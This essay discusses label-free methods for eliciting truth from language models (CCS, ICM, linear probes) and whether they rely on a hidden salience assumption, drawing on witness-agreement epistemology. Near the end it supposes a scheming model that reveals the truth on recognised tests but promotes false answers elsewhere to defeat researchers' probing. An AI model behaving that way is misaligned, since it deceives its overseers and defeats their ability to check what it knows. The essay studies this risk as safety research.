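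One experiment used human preferences between pairs of replies. Before giving the strong model any labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, including the replies that people had rated worst. This taught the model about this kind of text without revealing which replies people preferred. The share of the gap recovered rose by about 10–20%, even though the comparison model trained on correct labels got the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or from stronger models, so the strong model may have learned something useful from the text itself.

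Another experiment measured salience by how well a linear probe could read the right answer from the model's final activations, averaged over a set of language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, golden labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with golden labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on golden labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from the model. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports an effect in the same direction. Someone could therefore train a model on imperfect human labels first and then look for the truth with a simple probe.

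Neither experiment shows that truth can become more salient than a competing feature this way. The probe that reached 78% was trained with golden labels, while CCS would have to find the same direction without them. Training can also make one feature easier to read while making a competing feature even easier to read. Training on weak labels might make the weak model's mistakes more prominent as well, and training on political text might strengthen political leaning along with factual correctness. Canavan and colleagues left out methods that fine-tune the model, so they did not test this repair on their datasets.

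*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also gives a reason its results could be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text, but the strong models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a weaker model's errors. Imitating the supervisor could therefore be much more salient for a model supervised by humans than it was in these tests. The paper lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open questions.

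### Listing the candidates and choosing among them

Collin Burns's 2022 proposal, to list the truth-like features and pick one using a little extra information, doesn't require truth to be the most salient feature. The principal-component ensembles are a rough version of this idea. They find 128 or 256 candidate components without labels, then weight them by their success on easy labelled questions. These ensembles are the closest thing to an experimental test of the proposal so far, and their results are mixed, though a fairer test would select a single candidate instead of blending them all.

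Farquhar and colleagues replied that the list of candidates won't be short, because models represent the beliefs of many different agents. But its length may matter less than this suggests. If each question with a known answer halves the list, twenty questions are enough to narrow a million candidates to about one.

The harder part is finding questions that have answers we can trust and that the remaining candidate features disagree about. For example, to eliminate a feature that predicts a reviewer's verdict, we need programs with known flaws that the reviewer tends to miss. More questions about cats and sums would not help. Researchers can plant such flaws, but a feature that detects planted flaws might still miss natural ones.

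The reply by Farquhar and colleagues is more persuasive as a point about coverage than about numbers. To eliminate a viewpoint, we need at least one question whose known answer contradicts it. Such questions are easy to find for popular superstitions, but there are none for a viewpoint that is mistaken only about things nobody has been able to check.

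## Is the salience prior a trusted assumption in disguise?

Label-free methods are meant for questions that no human judge can answer reliably. But anyone who accepts such a method's verdict on the program still relies on something unchecked. We can state the worry as an argument in five steps:

1. Many sets of answers satisfy the method's objective.
2. Salience largely decides which of them the method finds.
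3. So the answers are true only if truth is the most salient feature for this model, this prompt and this dataset.
4. Where nobody has correct labels, nothing inside the method confirms that it is.
5. So anyone who uses the answers is trusting the salience prior, much as other people trust a human judge.

### How well the steps hold up

The opening claim is a theorem for CCS, whose loss can reach zero for any set of answers. It needs rewording for ICM, which ranks labellings by score instead of accepting or rejecting them, and could rank a false one highest.

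Salience largely determines which feature a consistency search finds, but chance can also affect the result. In the 2023 experiments, some CCS probes found a random word even where the right topic was more prominent, depending only on their starting values. ICM's result may also depend on the order of its search. This dependence on chance doesn't help the user, because a random starting value has no more connection to truth than a prominent word does.

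The claim that truth must be the most salient feature is too strong. A probe that predicts a reviewer's opinion would also be right about the cats, the sum and the Sun. Combining many principal components can also recover some truth when no single prominent direction does. Methods that settle on one feature are dependable only if the most salient feature is truth or agrees with truth on the questions at hand. That condition is easier to meet, but it could still fail on the program, where the reviewer missed a flaw.

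If CCS gives different answers from different random starts, at least some of the probes must be wrong. But agreement between runs doesn't confirm that the method found truth. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, most of the probes agreed with one another in following her opinion instead of the review.

### Where people still decide

Neither method removes human judgement completely. People make the following choices before anyone sees an answer.

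| Choice | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the question and of the two opposite answers | The description of the task, such as "more helpful and harmless" |
| Dataset | Which examples to include, and how to balance the right answers | Which examples to include |
| Logical rules | The two answers can't both be right | For example, A can't be better than B while B is better than A |
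| Layer | Which layer's activations to use | None |
| Sign | Which of the two groups means "true" | None, since the labels are ordinary words |
| Search settings | The number of random starts | The weight α, the number of random labels at the start and when to stop |

Some of these choices require only an understanding of the task, but others are hard to make well without correct answers. Canavan et al. and Wen et al. both used labels to choose the layer for CCS, and Wen et al. found that its accuracy varied a lot between layers. Someone with no labels would have to copy the layer from another task and hope it suited the new one.

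This is still far less human input than ordinary labelling requires. Labelling the 2,560 training claims that Wen and colleagues used for GSM8K takes 2,560 yes/no judgements. Choosing a sign takes one, and choosing the best of 32 layers provides at most as much information as five such judgements. But each of these judgements matters more, because the wrong sign would reverse every answer, whereas one wrong label among 2,560 would hardly affect the result.

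Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow, that ICM label which of two replies follows a principle better, and that people then check whether the model interprets the principle as intended. This moves human judgement from individual replies to the principles and their interpretation. The check is essential because a model could apply a mistaken reading of "harmless" with perfect consistency.

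### Two witnesses who agree

Philosophers who study coherence often compare it to agreement between witnesses. Suppose two witnesses report independently on whether John was at the scene of a robbery, and both say "Yes". Beforehand, "Yes" and "No" were equally likely, and each witness is right 70% of the time.

If John was there, the chance that both say so is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If he wasn't, the chance that both make the same mistake is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that he was there:

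0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

Agreement has raised our confidence from 70% to 84%. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a general formula for independent sources that are equally reliable. The probability that all their reports are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here aᵢ is the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly i of the n statements are false, and x is the chance that a source makes a report if the report is false, divided by the chance if it is true. For our witnesses, x = 0.3/0.7. They make the same statement, so their reports are either both true or both false. That gives a₁ = 0, and even prior odds give a₀ = a₂ = 0.5. The formula gives 84% again.

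The effect of agreement depends on how reliable each witness is.

| Each witness is right | Confidence if two agree | Confidence if five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 99% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 31% | 12% |

If each witness is right only 50% of the time, their agreement is not evidence either way, however many witnesses there are. Accuracy could fall below 50% on a question where most people share a misconception, and agreement would then be evidence against what the witnesses say.

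These figures also depend on the witnesses not influencing each other. If every other witness just copies the first, our confidence stays at 70% however many there are, because, as Bovens and Hartmann note, sources acting in unison are no different from a single source. If a second witness copies half the time and otherwise reports independently, our confidence rises only to 75%.

We don't know how closely a language model's answers resemble copied testimony. They all come from the same weights, trained on the same text, so one widespread misconception can affect many of them. A model that answers "Yes" to both "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?" and "Is the Earth motionless?" may be drawing on the same old astronomy book. The comparison is inexact because the witnesses report on a single event, while ICM's labels are about different claims. The labels share a concept, which may or may not be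 truth.

CCS and ICM weaken the evidence further by searching for answers that agree. Agreement between witnesses is informative because they might have disagreed. If a detective hears one witness say "Yes" and keeps interviewing others until somebody confirms it, the detective will always find a second "Yes" eventually, so finding one adds nothing to the original 70%. The margin by which the best set of answers outscores its rivals may still be informative, just as the number of witnesses the detective dismissed would be. But that margin mainly measures how strongly the model favours one set, which may not be the true one.

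### Can agreement create credibility?

Whether coherent beliefs deserve trust is an old question in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines coherentism as the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together with other beliefs. Critics raise two objections that apply almost directly to CCS. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it provides no link to the world. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent set of beliefs may have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) gives the example of a well-written novel, which can be more coherent than reality without being true.

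The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement between reports can increase their credibility but can't create it. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if enough independent witnesses tell the same story, the only available explanation is that the story is true, even if no witness was credible to begin with.

Lewis was right under the standard definitions. If a report on its own has no effect on the probability of a statement, the witness must be equally likely to make the report whether the statement is true or false. If two such witnesses are independent, the chance that both make the report is also the same in either case, so by Bayes' rule, their agreement doesn't change the statement's probability.

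Some philosophers reject this way of framing the question. Michael Huemer published an early version of the proof in 1997 but later preferred other definitions of independence and of a report without credibility. Under these later definitions, agreement can raise the probability, though he hasn't shown that it must. Poston (2021) examines the proofs in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, using a model of coherence based on explanation instead of probability. According to Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Poston thinks BonJour's defeat is an artefact of the probabilistic framework.

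Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need some individual credibility, but argues that this doesn't refute coherentism because coherentists can accept it too. This is the most useful reply for thinking about language models, because it leads us to ask where a model's individual answers get their credibility.

ICM got accurate labels from base models that did little better than guessing without examples. But even random labels in the prompt improved accuracy on GSM8K, so the model probably already had some relevant ability that the plain question didn't bring out.

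This ability comes from training on text that people wrote, much of it about things they saw, measured or calculated. Coherence can then use this existing connection to the world. But the connection is strongest where people wrote down what is true and weakest where nobody knew the answer, as with a flaw that no programmer has noticed.

### More coherent doesn't always mean more likely to be true

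Even when every source has some credibility, a more coherent set of reports isn't always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann prove this by comparing two sets of three statements. Before anyone reports, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true. The sets differ in how the remaining 95% is divided among the cases where one, two or three statements are false.

They then compare the sets at two levels of reliability. At 0.9, a source is a tenth as likely to make a false report as a true one, and at 0.5 it is half as likely.

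| Reliability of the sources | Probability that set A is true | Probability that set B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Set B is more likely to be true when the sources are very reliable, and set A is more likely to be true when they are less reliable. If we call A more coherent, the top row is a case where the more coherent set is less likely to be true. If we call B more coherent, the bottom row is such a case. This problem arises however we measure coherence, as long as the measure depends only on the probabilities of the statements and not on who reports them.

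This result doesn't apply exactly to ICM, because ICM compares different labellings of the same claims, and its labels aren't independent reports. The theorem also shows only what can happen in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability most of the time. Coherence can therefore be a useful guide that sometimes fails, which fits ICM's record reasonably well. To know whether coherence has failed on a particular task, a user still needs some idea of how reliable the sources are.

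### Every learner needs an assumption

Defenders of these methods can reply that all learning depends on assumptions that the data doesn't prove. Correct labels don't remove the need for such assumptions. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were trained on correct labels and still failed on negated sentences.

The same is true of trust in human judges. We might trust a security reviewer because she found flaws we already knew about, and then assume that her skill carries over to programs nobody else has checked. If we accept that assumption about a reviewer, it seems unfair to reject a method because it makes a similar one about a model.

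This reply is right that needing an assumption isn't a defect in itself, but some assumptions are easier to check than others. Suppose a probe trained on labels gets 90 out of 100 randomly chosen test questions right. Its true accuracy on questions of that kind is probably within about six points of 90%. The user didn't have to trust the learner's preferences, because the test measured the accuracy of the probe they produced. Without labels for the task, the user can't run this test and has to argue from other tasks instead.

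Farquhar and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with those who expect a linear probe to find knowledge instead of one of many other features. That seems fair when somebody relies on a probe for an important decision. It is a less persuasive reason to stop studying such methods, since meeting that burden requires experiments.

### Testing the assumption where answers are known

An assumption about a model has some advantages over trust in a person. Researchers can run the same model on thousands of questions, repeat the test with different prompts and look at its activations. They can't do this with a human judge, who gets tired and may learn from the test. An unsupervised method also isn't optimized for a particular judge's approval, so it is less likely to reproduce that judge's mistakes.

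Suppose researchers tried a method on 50 tasks with known answers and it found the truth every time. They could be 95% confident that the method fails on fewer than about 6% of such tasks. That would be better evidence than most people have about the judges they rely on. But the calculation assumes that the next task comes from the same collection as the 50, and a task that nobody can check could not have been in that collection, because every task in it had a known answer.

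The tasks that people can check may also be the ones where truth is most salient. People can check sums because they know how to do them, which is also why a model's training text contains many correct sums. Wen and colleagues consider the related concern that their models' training text might include the benchmarks themselves. They couldn't examine the Llama models' training data, but they point out that they had reformatted two of the datasets and that the models did little better than guessing without examples. This makes memorised answers less likely to explain the results, but it doesn't address the broader concern, because a model can learn to recognise correct arithmetic without having seen the test.

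The blog posts are a better test, because ICM was far more accurate on them than the human annotators were. So the method can sometimes recover information that people can't easily extract. But the competing features were probably weak, because people don't share a detailed theory that gives the wrong answer for each post. A false belief that many people hold firmly would compete more strongly with the truth.

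TruthfulQA contains such beliefs, and ICM did well on it, although ICM's rule for that dataset used the correct labels. But these popular myths may be unusually easy to reject because people have written a great deal debunking them. No such text would exist for a myth that nobody has yet recognised.

### Do stronger models make truth more salient?

Wen and colleagues found that ICM improves as models get more capable. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than golden labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama but about as well with the 70-billion-parameter version. When they used ICM to train reward models on 5,000 examples, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

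If this trend continued, the salience prior would become safer as models improved. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to beat human supervision once models are broadly better than people at the tasks. That is a reasonable hope, since a method can only elicit judgements the model is able to make.

In the same experiments, however, ICM with 5,000 examples was slightly better than human supervision on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. Wen and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a model's existing abilities limit what an unsupervised method can achieve. Higher accuracy on these tests also doesn't show whether ICM has found truth or informed human opinion, because the two agree on most of the questions.

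A stronger model may represent human beliefs just as clearly as it represents the truth. It would be better both at finding the flaw in the program and at predicting that the reviewer will miss it. Farquhar and colleagues also expect very capable systems to represent the knowledge of other capable systems, not only of people. In their example, a system imagines being wrong about a particular claim in order to reason about it. That imagined viewpoint could match the system's own knowledge on everything except that claim, and then no list of easy questions would expose the difference.

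They also consider it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the agents they simulate. If so, the two might be easier to separate in more capable models. But the researchers tried and failed to think of a consistency property that would pick out a system's own knowledge.

### Failures that nobody notices

The harm a false assumption does depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Canavan and colleagues discuss using unsupervised methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If such a method marked illegal actions as legal, its reports would look the same as if there were nothing to find. They warn that a method's inadequacy could "remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They apply this warning to their own tests too, because a method could pass all of them and still meet an unforeseen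 problem in real use.

Human judges can also fail silently. If the reviewer misses the flaw, her report will describe the program as safe. Several reviewers with different backgrounds provide some protection, because they are less likely to miss the same things. Several models provide less protection if they were trained on much of the same text.

Fluent explanations may not reveal the problem either. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared language models' advice on two technical tasks with their reasons for it. When optimising compilers, the programs that turn source code into computer instructions, the models often made successful changes but misidentified why they worked. When tuning the settings of a training run, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were equally coherent in both cases.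 This is a small, single-author study that didn't test CCS or ICM, but it is another example of coherent answers that contain other failures.

More seriously, a model might deliberately undermine attempts to find out what it knows. Canavan and colleagues mention such "scheming" AI systems but didn't test for them. A scheming model could let researchers find the truth on tasks it recognised as tests and make a false set of answers more prominent elsewhere, so success on checkable tasks would be poor evidence about the rest. A human judge can also have a motive to deceive, but people have long experience of looking for such motives in one another, and nobody has comparable experience with language models.

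### Moving trust can still be worthwhile

The five-step argument supports the claim that unsupervised methods still require trust, but in something different. Their users rely less on a judge's opinion of each answer and more on an assumption about which feature a model makes prominent. This change still helps if the assumption is less risky than the judge, or if it fails on different questions.

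Farquhar and colleagues, who criticised CCS, didn't go that far. They had spent a lot of time trying to use CCS to detect deception, by comparing what it found inside a model with what the model claimed. By the end of 2023, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, but only 70% confident of this for consistency-based methods in general, which left considerable room for a better method to help. These figures predate ICM and are judgements about usefulness, which depends on more than whether a method finds truth.

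A label-free method can help a human reviewer even if it is no more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose half of a large set of programs have flaws, and the reviewer and the method each judge about 70% of the programs correctly, whether or not a program has a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 58% of the programs and be right about 84% of those. The other 42% are the ones to examine more closely.

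The benefit disappears if the method has learned to predict the reviewer. The two would then agree on nearly every program, so their agreement would add almost nothing to the reviewer's own 70%. ICM can't have been copying all the annotators' mistakes on the blog posts, but its success at predicting majority preferences on Alpaca suggests that it may share the mistakes most people make. The value of a second opinion depends on how often both are wrong about the same examples, but Wen and colleagues report only how accurate ICM and the human judges each were.
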